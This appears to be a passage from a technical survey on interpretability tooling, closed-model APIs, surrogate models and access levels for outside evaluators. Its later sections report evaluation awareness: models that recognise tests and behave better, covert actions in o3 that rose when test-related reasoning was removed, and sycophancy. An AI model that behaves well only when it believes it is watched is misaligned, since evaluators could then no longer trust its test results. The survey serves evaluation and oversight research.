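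| Queries and keys | 32 × 5,120 × N × 2 | 2.7 GB | 43 GB |
| One residual vector per layer and token | 32 × 4,096 × N × 2 | 2.1 GB | 34 GB |

The last column is the longest input the model accepts. Attention patterns overtake MLP activations at just 448 tokens. Leaving out the half of each pattern that is always zero would save only a factor of two. The queries and keys are about 50 times smaller than the patterns at 8,192 tokens and about 800 times smaller at 131,072. (They take only 5,120 numbers per layer and token because groups of four heads share their keys.)

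This matters most for AI agents, which add every file they read and every command's output to their context. Near the end of a 131,072-token transcript, the attention weights for one new token take up 268 MB, compared with 0.26 MB for its residual vectors. Standard attention code stores these weights for every token, so processing the whole transcript in one pass would take about 1.1 TB for a single layer. One GPU can't hold nearly that much, even if the code deletes each layer's weights before starting the next.

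A researcher who wants to know why an agent ran a particular command can save the queries and keys and recompute the attention weights only for the tokens where the command begins. But those weights may omit part of the mechanism. In induction, for example, they would leave out the previous token head.

Collecting data to train features takes far more storage than studying one transcript. Goodfire saved one layer's residual stream for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models.

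### Slower software with fuller access

The most direct remedy is to turn off the optimisations. Hugging Face's Transformers library can run attention step by step and keep the attention patterns, and ordinary hooks and gradients then work. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a tool that gives the parts of different models the same names and switches to this slower attention when the user asks for patterns.

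The overhead of recording depends heavily on how much data leaves the GPU. Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 575% to 726% when they recorded 325 quantities, including attention patterns, while a model processed prompts. Recording a small set of quantities added 13% to 32%. The higher overhead came from both slower attention and moving the data. Moving the data probably contributed more, because discarding the recordings for some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

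TransformerLens gives the most convenient access on a single machine. One call can return almost all of a model's activations, and TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows how a hook can replace an activation or alter a gradient. The older TransformerLens interface rewrites the weights by folding in part of the normalisation and centring them. This leaves the predictions essentially unchanged but alters the activations, so a probe trained on the original model may not work on them. According to TransformerLens, version 3 keeps the original values by default.

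NNsight, a library from a group at Northeastern University, instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and lets researchers read and change its activations and compute gradients. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that activation patching on 32 prompts of the John and Mary type in Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second with either NNsight or TransformerLens. Loading the model took 21 seconds with TransformerLens and 6 with NNsight.

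The same group runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service for researchers without enough GPUs. NNsight turns the experiment into a graph of operations, and the server runs it alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher requests. In their tests, patching was faster on NDIF than on their own computing cluster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The service has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, split across many GPUs.

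Remote access works best when the server does the analysis. The log-odds for a patched prompt take only a few bytes to send, but downloading 137 GB of attention patterns would take 38 minutes at 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the group's tests. *eDIF* (2025) reports that users of a European version of the service had long downloads for activation data and occasional interruptions.

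### Recording inside a fast engine

Other tools work inside vLLM. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM's built-in feature saves the hidden states of selected layers, but only for prompt tokens.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK government, can read the residual stream and add vectors to it during generation. It ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM. In the developers' test of generating 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The patching times above measured a single batch, whereas vLLM's advantage is in generating many long answers, so the results are consistent. The plugin also works on models with a trillion parameters. The developers cite research that found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, a model of that size, but not in smaller models.

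IBM's vLLM Hook can capture hidden states, queries and keys, and can also steer the model by changing hidden states. Yu and colleagues, who built a competing tool, tested the first version of vLLM Hook at one request per second. They found that the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds instead of 12 to 34, and later tokens took five to eight times as long as usual. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that builds the capture step into vLLM's CUDA graphs. The paper describes the remaining overhead as small but gives no figure. The tool recomputes attention patterns for chosen heads from the saved queries and keys.

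Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, reads activations but does not change them. It copies them to a separate area of GPU memory and moves them out while the model keeps running. With seven recording points per layer, its overhead was 0.4% to 6.8% in Hugging Face models, compared with 54% to 71% for NNsight.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, used different software to capture the attention, MLP and layer outputs of models split across four GPUs. They report about 20 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B. Their headline 41-fold speed-up is relative to a method that reruns the model for every layer, so it doesn't measure how much recording slows normal generation. The numbers also need checking, because the caption of one speed table includes a note to replace dummy values, and another table gives steering results for layers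 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

Khatri's tool, Undercurrent, runs probes on live requests and can stop a response when a probe raises an alarm, but it can't change activations. Khatri measured its overhead only for GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where it was too small to distinguish from normal variation. On a GPU, each token takes much less time, so the same probe would take up a larger share of that time.

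| Tool | Can read | Can change | Gradients | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with standard attention | Nearly everything, including patterns | Yes | Yes | Depends on the data saved; memory for patterns grows with N² |
| TransformerLens | Nearly everything, including patterns | Yes | Yes | Similar to NNsight for patching; 45 times slower than vLLM-Lens for bulk generation |
| NNsight, local | Nearly everything; patterns with standard attention | Yes | Yes | 54–71% overhead with seven recording points per layer |
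| NNsight through NDIF | The same | Yes | Yes | A roughly constant network delay, plus downloads |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries, keys | Hidden states | No | No figure |
| DMI-Lib | Most activations; patterns only with standard attention | No | No | 0.4–6.8% overhead with seven recording points per layer |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream | No | About 20% slower than vLLM |
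| Distributed capture | Attention, MLP and layer outputs | Adds steering vectors | No | About 20 tokens per second at 70B; no baseline without capture |
| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | No | No | Undetectable for GPT-2 on a laptop; unmeasured on GPUs |

The fast engines don't run the backward pass, so they can't support attribution patching or attribution graphs, but they are good for running probes, steering and collecting training data for learned features. For a circuit study of an agent's behaviour, a sensible approach is to generate the transcript with a fast engine, save its tokens, and rerun the important passage with its preceding context in NNsight or TransformerLens. The two programs' results will probably differ slightly, so the researcher should check that the rerun gives the recorded tokens similar probabilities as the original run did.

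### From a capture error to a false finding

Suppose a researcher uses vLLM to study how a Llama-type model comes to prefer "Mary" to "John". The plan is to read the residual stream after each layer with the logit lens, using one shared normalisation scale. The script keeps only the first vector that each layer returns, so it records MLP outputs instead. With invented numbers, and a preference of 0.4 before layer 20, the results might be:

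| Layer | Attention adds | MLP adds | True reading | Recorded reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 21 | +1.2 | −0.2 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| 22 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 23 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 |

The preference for "Mary" actually grows until layer 22 and then falls slightly, but in the recorded readings it seems to emerge at layer 20, disappear at layer 21 and end as a preference for "John". The researcher might then search layer 21 for heads that suppress the right answer, even though attention in that layer promotes it more than anything else in the table does.

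A steering experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake, because adding a vector $v$ to the first output gives $(h + v) + r = x + v$, which is the intended change to the stream. But if the researcher patches by replacing $h$ with a complete stream vector $x^*$ from another run, the next layer receives $x^* + r$, which counts most of the stream twice.

The same error can affect safety tools. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training. It measures how well the model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper's example code for running Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM keeps only the first output of a layer, which, according to Khatri, is the MLP output. The paper's own results don't depend on this code because they came from Hugging Face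 Transformers. But anyone who used the code with the published thresholds would apply them to a different activation, and could flag a safe model or pass a modified one.

Software updates can cause similar problems. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of Transformers changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from a tuple, a list-like container, to a single tensor, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, code that used to take the first item in the container would take the first prompt in the batch. An instruction meant to zero the last token's whole residual vector in every prompt could instead zero one number out of 4,096 at each token of the first prompt. The model's output would barely change, and the researcher might conclude that the layer's output at the last token doesn't matter.

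Some checks catch these errors early. Dumas's tool tests whether activations have the expected shape, attention weights sum to one and interventions change the output. The shape test alone would miss the vLLM error. Khatri compares residual streams from vLLM and Transformers token by token, at the first and last layers of two tiny models. They must agree to within one part in a thousand, whereas reading the MLP output instead of the residual stream gives an error about as large as the stream itself. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, compared a new vLLM-based tool with other interpretability software on more than 50 models and found incorrect outputs in several cases.

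Researchers can run a similar test on their own model by recording the residual stream at every position after some layer, feeding it into the next layer of a copy running in Transformers, and comparing the final logits with those from the original run. Writing the recorded vector back to where it was read isn't enough, because the logits would stay the same even if the researchers had mistakenly recorded an MLP output instead of the residual stream.

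## Closed models that return only text or token probabilities

A researcher studying a commercial model usually can't run it themselves because they don't have its weights. The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests. If GPT-2 small were available only through such an API, a researcher who sent it the John and Mary prompt would get, besides the text, at most a few numbers derived from the final logits. Many newer models don't return those numbers either.

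### What the main APIs return in late 2026

Token probabilities are returned as log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its chosen token and the most likely alternatives. *Create chat completion*, in OpenAI's API reference, allows up to 20 alternatives per position. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers must leave the log-probability setting out of requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the earlier GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* permits the setting only with reasoning switched off. Of these, only GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return log-probabilities, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't switch reasoning off.

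APIs don't always behave as documented. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternative tokens, while GPT-5.2 returned a server error whenever users requested two or more. One user's similar requests to GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days before.

Claude's API doesn't provide log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a guide to calling Claude with OpenAI's software, lists that field as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says the service silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a script could run without an error and collect no log-probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older model, returned log-probabilities to Chlenski and colleagues. Access to Google's models also depends on the interface, since a developer reported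 in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Google's OpenAI-compatible service rejected the log-probability setting for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Providers have restricted probability outputs for security reasons, after richer outputs leaked the width and final layer of commercial models.

Providers of closed models also withhold the text a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, describes how developers can get a summary instead of the raw text. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. On Claude 5 and later models, it omits even the summary unless the developer asks for it. A summary can suggest what to test, but it only describes the reasoning text and contains no activations.

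### What two log-probabilities reveal

Let $z$ be the final residual vector at the last position after normalisation, and $u_t$ the logit for token $t$. The log-probability of that token is

$$\log p_t = u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s e^{u_s}$$

$C$ depends on every token in the vocabulary, so 20 log-probabilities aren't enough to recover it or any single logit. But $C$ is the same for all tokens and cancels when a researcher subtracts one log-probability from another:

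$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = d \cdot z$$

Here $d$ is again the row of $W_U$ for "Mary" minus the row for "John". The researcher can therefore use the API to measure the model's final representation exactly along one direction, without seeing $z$ or $d$.

Deleting part of the input turns this reading into a causal test. Suppose that a model must answer "true" or "false" about a passage, and the API returns log-probabilities of −0.2 for "true" and −1.9 for "false". The log-odds are 1.7. Without the passage's third sentence, the log-probabilities become −0.9 and −0.6, and the log-odds fall to −0.3. That sentence therefore has an attribution of 2.0:

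$$\Delta\ell = d\cdot z - d\cdot z' = d \cdot \Delta z = \lVert d \rVert\, \lVert \Delta z \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $z'$ is the representation after the deletion, $\Delta z$ is $z - z'$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta z$ and $d$. Testing every sentence in a prompt of $N$ sentences takes $N+1$ requests. The result is real evidence of what the answer depends on, though a passage with a sentence missing may read oddly, and some of the effect could come from that.

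None of this identifies a component inside the model. Direct logit attribution splits $d \cdot z$ into contributions from heads and MLPs, but the API returns only their total, so the three toy models with log-odds of 2.5 would look identical. Deleting a sentence doesn't separate such models either, because it removes that sentence's keys and values from every layer at once, and any later component could be responsible for the change. An attribution of 2.0 could also come from a small $\Delta z$ that points along $d$ or from a large one that is almost perpendicular to it.

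Hidden reasoning makes the measurement harder to interpret. The formula holds for a fixed sequence of tokens before the answer, but a reasoning model generates some of those tokens itself, and they can differ between identical requests. Deleting a sentence may change the answer directly or change the reasoning that leads to it. Anthropic doesn't let developers turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2.

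With only text, a researcher can still estimate log-odds by repeating a request and counting the answers. If a model answers "true" 90 times and "false" 10 times, the estimate is log 9, or about 2.2. This estimate averages over many hidden lines of reasoning and is no longer a projection of any one vector. If all 100 answers are "true", the counts give no finite estimate.

Some developers also restrict deletion tests on an AI agent's history. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops the model's earlier reasoning if the user edits the middle of a conversation, so deleting a file from the history to see whether the agent relied on it would also remove that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter rule for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2: users can't edit the context around the model's reasoning during a multi-turn conversation. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop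 others from training models on Claude's outputs, and says it still supports legitimate edits by other means.

### Using an open model as a stand-in

Since the internals of a closed model are out of reach, many researchers study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested how far such a surrogate agrees with its target. They used 11 models from four families:

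- Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters
- Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

They ran the Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B themselves, with full access to their activations. They reached the other six models through APIs, including the larger Llama models, which they treated as closed because they lacked the computing power to run them.

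The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages with true-or-false questions. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false", then deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions, for a total of 27,516 deletions. They defined four measures:

1. **Prediction fidelity** compares two models' log-odds.
2. **Attribution fidelity** compares the changes in log-odds after the same deletions.
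3. **Mechanistic fidelity** compares internal signals, such as how much attention each sentence receives or how far its deletion moves the final representation.
4. **Cross-level fidelity** tests whether the surrogate's internal signals predict the target's attributions.

Each score is a squared correlation, $r^2$, which is 0 if two sets of numbers have no linear relationship and 1 if one is an exact linear function of the other. These are the medians over pairs of models:

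| BoolQ comparison | Open pairs | Open with closed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.718 |
| Attributions | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | – | – |
| Size of $\Delta z$ | 0.843 | – | – |
| Alignment of $\Delta z$ with $d$ | 0.201 | – | – |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The models attended to much the same sentences, but their attention was almost no guide to which way a sentence pushed the answer. This is partly because attention weights are never negative, whereas attributions can be. Average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the absolute size of another model's attributions, or 14% for sentences in the passage alone. These averages cover every head and layer, so an individual head's pattern could still be informative.

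The high score for the size of $\Delta z$ is also partly misleading, because deleting an instruction moves the final representation a lot in every model. Shuffling the values among segments with the same role and position still gave an agreement of 0.681. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599, and shuffling reduced it to 0.046.

The attribution result is more robust. Random variation in the hosted models explains very little of the disagreement, since it would still have allowed a score of at least 0.913. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution agreement to 0.168, while prediction agreement stayed at 0.719.

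If an API returns only the top tokens, "false" can drop off the list when the model is nearly certain of "true", and the log-odds are then unknown. Chlenski and colleagues left those cases out. When they substituted an extreme value instead, the median attribution agreement between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They regard the lower figure as an artefact, but leaving the cases out means that the study provides less evidence about the prompts on which hosted models are most confident.

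### Holding the correct answer fixed

The scores of 0.718 and 0.451 are not quite comparable, so on their own they don't show that models agree on answers but disagree on the reasons. Suppose two models give log-odds near +5 for every passage where "true" is correct and near −5 for every other passage, with unrelated variation around those values. Their log-odds would correlate strongly over the whole set but not at all among the "true" passages. The overall score would mostly reflect that both models got the answers right. Attributions are less affected, because subtracting one log-odds value from another removes the gap between the two groups.

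Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores with the correct answer held fixed:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears, and it reverses when both models answer correctly, so those models agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. Prediction agreement is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

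Qwen 2.5 14B was a much better surrogate for GPT-4o on prompts where Qwen's answer rested strongly on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of prompts where this reliance was strongest, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. In that third, a sentence chosen at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63%. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence instead didn't help identify where the two models agreed.

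True-or-false questions are an easy case for this method because the answer is a single token. An open-ended reply involves hundreds of choices, with no obvious pair of tokens to compare. The study also didn't patch activations or compare individual heads, features or circuits. It shows how far two models rely on the same evidence in a prompt, but not whether they process that evidence in the same way.

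### Circuits that recur within a family

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence on circuits. It studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data with checkpoints saved throughout training, and looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were the John and Mary task, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing a range of years such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

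The heads in the John and Mary circuit changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, while others took over. To find out whether the circuit's method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure three links: from the final heads to the logits, from the S-inhibition heads to the final heads, and from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the named heads by the effect of ablating every component that could act there. The scores were generally above 50% and stayed stable after the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models.

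The algorithm carried over, though different heads implemented it and some details varied. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate token heads, but larger Pythia models did. Heads that suppress repeated names lowered the right answer's score in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mainly suppressed the wrong name. A researcher who assumed that these heads have the same effect in both families would get its sign wrong in one of them.

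These results are compatible with the BoolQ study. The Pythia models share their architecture and training data, and the tasks are simple enough that there may be few good ways to do them. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks could allow more varied algorithms. Even models from the same developer can behave differently. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction agreement of about 0.84 on a harder reasoning test, but when Chlenski and colleagues changed the system prompt, the shifts in the two models' log-odds had an $r^2$ below 0.1.

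Using a surrogate to make a claim about a closed model is reasonable when the claim is about a general method on a simple task, the two models had similar training, and their attributions agree on the prompts in question. If the claim is only that GPT-4o relied on a certain sentence, deleting the sentence tests this directly, so there is little need to infer it from Qwen. Qwen is then mainly useful for choosing which sentences to delete.

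A claim that a closed model uses name mover heads is much harder to support, since nobody outside the company can patch those heads. The best available check is to test a behavioural prediction. The circuit in GPT-2 small correctly implied that mentioning "Mary" a second time would cause more errors, and anyone can run the same test on a model that returns text. A positive result would be consistent with name movers, but also with any other mechanism that rules out repeated names.

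### Whether research on closed models is reliable

Some researchers doubt that closed models can support general scientific claims. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems.

A provider may change or withdraw a closed model. One study tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers and found differences in performance as large as 60%. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment. Providers do announce some changes. OpenAI reported on 7 October that it had moved the name "chat-latest" to a new snapshot, and it gave July and August 2026 as shutdown dates for several GPT-5 models. But it now marks the "system fingerprint", a code that helped developers notice changes in how it ran a model, as deprecated.

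In the BoolQ study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeat runs, but the attributions from those runs had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. Individual scores involving Gemini rose by up to 0.058, while the median over all pairs of models rose only from 0.451 to 0.456. Unannounced changes therefore seem most dangerous for detailed claims about one model.

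The second problem is that a commercial product contains more than a language model. It may add a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or a calculator, so a correct sum might come from the calculator. The third problem is that text output leaves out information. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of someone who forgot a pillow and filled an old sweater with something else. A good test is whether the model finds "leaves" more likely than "water", but the text output can't show this if neither word is the model's top choice. Asking the model which word is more plausible tests a different skill, answering questions about language.

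They also respond to the objection that only closed models have the most advanced abilities. They reply that readers shouldn't accept a claim of better performance until someone has dealt with these problems. They make an exception for results that anyone can check, where this rule would seem too strict, because a valid mathematical proof remains valid even if the model that wrote it disappears. Others object that open models need expensive hardware and expertise. They point to cheap hosting services and to NDIF, and argue that convenience doesn't make an unreliable conclusion reliable.

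The best reason to study closed products is that hundreds of millions of people use them. Michaelov and colleagues agree that research on how AI affects people should generally study the systems people use. A single harmful answer can matter even if nobody can tell whether the model or a filter caused it. They recommend recording the model version and date for every experiment, and they think closed models could in principle become suitable for evaluations and comparisons if providers improved their practices. They don't extend this to mechanistic interpretability, because a permanently available version with a published system prompt would still not reveal any internal states.

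## How outside researchers get access to the internals of closed models

Company staff can record, patch and ablate activations in their own models as freely as anyone can in GPT-2. A few outside evaluators now work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Other evaluators get more than the public API returns, but usually too little to trace a circuit.

### Circuit studies by company staff

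*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was an early test of whether circuit analysis works on large models. It examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Direct logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at that size. The researchers used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLPs that affect the answer, including "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option. On ordinary questions, the queries and keys of these heads partly represented a letter's place in the list. When the researchers used random letters as labels, that representation explained only part of what the heads did.

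DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so outsiders can't even check the model's answers, let alone the patching results. They can only try the same methods on another model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, so outsiders can check its outputs for as long as Anthropic serves it. They can confirm that it answers "Austin" to the Dallas question and 95 to 36 + 59, but no prompt can reproduce the change from 95 to 98, which required suppressing features inside the model. Researchers have found Texas steps in open models, which makes one in Haiku more plausible, but testing for it requires access to Haiku's activations.

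### What each kind of access includes

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define the usual terms for levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or neuron activations. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model.

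Auditors can also have two other kinds of access. "De facto white-box" access lets them run any process on the model but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about the model, such as its training data, source code and the company's own test results.

For circuit analysis, it matters exactly which quantities a researcher gets and whether they can change them:

| Access | What the researcher gets | Circuit methods it permits |
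|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs | None, only tests of a circuit's behavioural predictions |
| Grey-box, probabilities | Log-probabilities as well | None, only log-odds and deletion tests |
| Grey-box, read-only activations | Some recorded activations | Probes; direct logit attribution if the separate outputs, final scale and unembedding are included |
| Grey-box, read-only activations and gradients | Gradients as well | Attribution patching, but no way to check its estimates |
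| De facto white-box | Any process, run on the company's servers | Potentially all of them |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full | All of them |

Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability as impossible with grey-box access. That is true if the access is to token probabilities, the example they use, but it is too strict if researchers can read activations, because they could then at least run probes.

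### Three access levels and the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drew up, commits the companies that sign it to giving evaluators appropriate access. It leaves open what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they match to three standards in the Code. Each level includes everything in the one before:

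| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Enough for circuit analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries, raw reasoning text, training checkpoints, versions without refusal training, safety filters switched off | No |
| AL2 | State of the art | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling controls, responses of the safety filters | No |
| AL3 | More innovative | Activations, gradients and logits, to view and change; fine-tuning with a custom objective | Yes |

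Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, though they had only public information.

The labels for access levels are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues define grey-box access to include some neuron activations, but their list for AL2 has none. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but puts selected activations in AL2. An evaluator promised AL2 could therefore run a probe under Hurel and colleagues' definition but not under Charnock and colleagues' list. Hurel and colleagues also include the weights in AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues don't list them. Without weights, an evaluator could still patch heads but couldn't work out how a head would act on inputs that nobody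 has run. A useful access agreement would list the specific quantities the evaluator will receive.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish between reading a model's internals and writing to them, which matters a lot for circuit analysis. Their AL2 allows fine-tuning, which is a kind of writing, but only AL3 allows full write access. Fine-tuning can't replace activation patching because it changes the weights for every later input, while a patch changes one activation in one run.

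Researchers also disagree about whom the Code's provision on internals covers. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators under Appendix 3.4 includes activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues apply the same appendix to outside evaluators, including its guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Hurel and colleagues also say the Code commits companies to giving outsiders access to internal components where appropriate.

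Appendix 3.5 of the Code covers independent evaluators separately. A company needn't use them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. So even on the broadest reading, the Code doesn't guarantee outsiders the access that circuit analysis needs. A company could argue that log-probabilities, rather than activations, are appropriate for a given test.

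### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, bases its case for access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every black-box evaluation. Evaluators can search the model's reasoning text for remarks about being tested, but the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

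The main evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which used probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that translates activations into text. According to Apollo Research, these methods found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated such awareness at a rate of 0.8%. In later work with natural language autoencoders, which also describe activations in text, Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time.

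If the readings are accurate, someone who relied on the reasoning text alone would miss most of the cases. But probes produce false alarms, and a tool that turns activations into sentences can add content that isn't in the activations. Outside researchers need access to the activations to measure these errors, which is one reason to give them access.

These readings suggest that information about being tested is present, but they are not circuits because they don't identify which words in the prompt revealed the test, which heads carried that information or how it changed the answer. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This is causal evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show the path from the prompt to the action.

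Apollo Research also cites its own work with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. However, the experiment required only editing the reasoning text, so it doesn't by itself justify access to activations.

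Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get, at a minimum, raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and intermediate activations. It also argues that if a company's own staff use a type of access in an evaluation, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the company can show they don't need it. That would move activations from Charnock and colleagues' experimental level into ordinary practice. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it evaluates models for these companies, but the principle of equal access is reasonable. Without equal access, a company can report an internal finding that its outside evaluators cannot check.

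Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a finite number of queries can show that a model sometimes fails, but not that it never will. Understanding the model's mechanism could help predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs. They accept that thorough analysis of this kind doesn't yet scale to large models, so their argument is about what access might make possible.

One example concerns sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answers to please the user. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. Few models would pass this test, because a model given the prompt "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere. It is more useful to test whether the information affects an answer that it shouldn't, which requires patching.

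### What companies risk

Activations can reveal weights, because an MLP's output $m_i$ is a linear function of its hidden activations $a_i$. In GPT-2 small, each entry of $m_i$ depends on 3,072 weights and one constant. If a researcher has both $a_i$ and $m_i$, each token gives one equation in those 3,073 unknowns. If the activations are varied enough, 3,073 tokens are enough to solve for them, and the same tokens work for every other entry of $m_i$. Four full-length prompts would supply that many tokens. Rounding would make the result approximate, and other parts of the model are harder to recover, but a company still has good reason not to release complete recordings of these activations.

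Some quantities reveal weights even faster. Casper and colleagues warn about products of weights and activations. For neuron $n$, that product is

$$c_{i,n} = a_{i,n}\,w_n$$

where $w_n$ is the neuron's column of output weights. Dividing $c_{i,n}$ by the activation gives the whole column from a single token. Unfortunately, $c_{i,n}$ is also the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, which is exactly what a circuit analysis needs to know. Sharing a small set of weights might be safer than sharing these products, so a rule that forbids only the sharing of weights would miss the problem.

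Evaluators could also misuse their access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of someone using a version without refusal training to help with a cyberattack. Leaked details of how to get around a safety filter would also help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry design ideas between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of this, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

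Giving outside researchers access also takes staff time. Someone has to build the access controls, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and the few people who know how may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard agreements and a dedicated contact person.

Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts on the risks of giving outsiders access. They list seven risks, including model theft, tampering, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation should have ended. They think companies restrict access so tightly partly because there is no agreed way to assess such risks.

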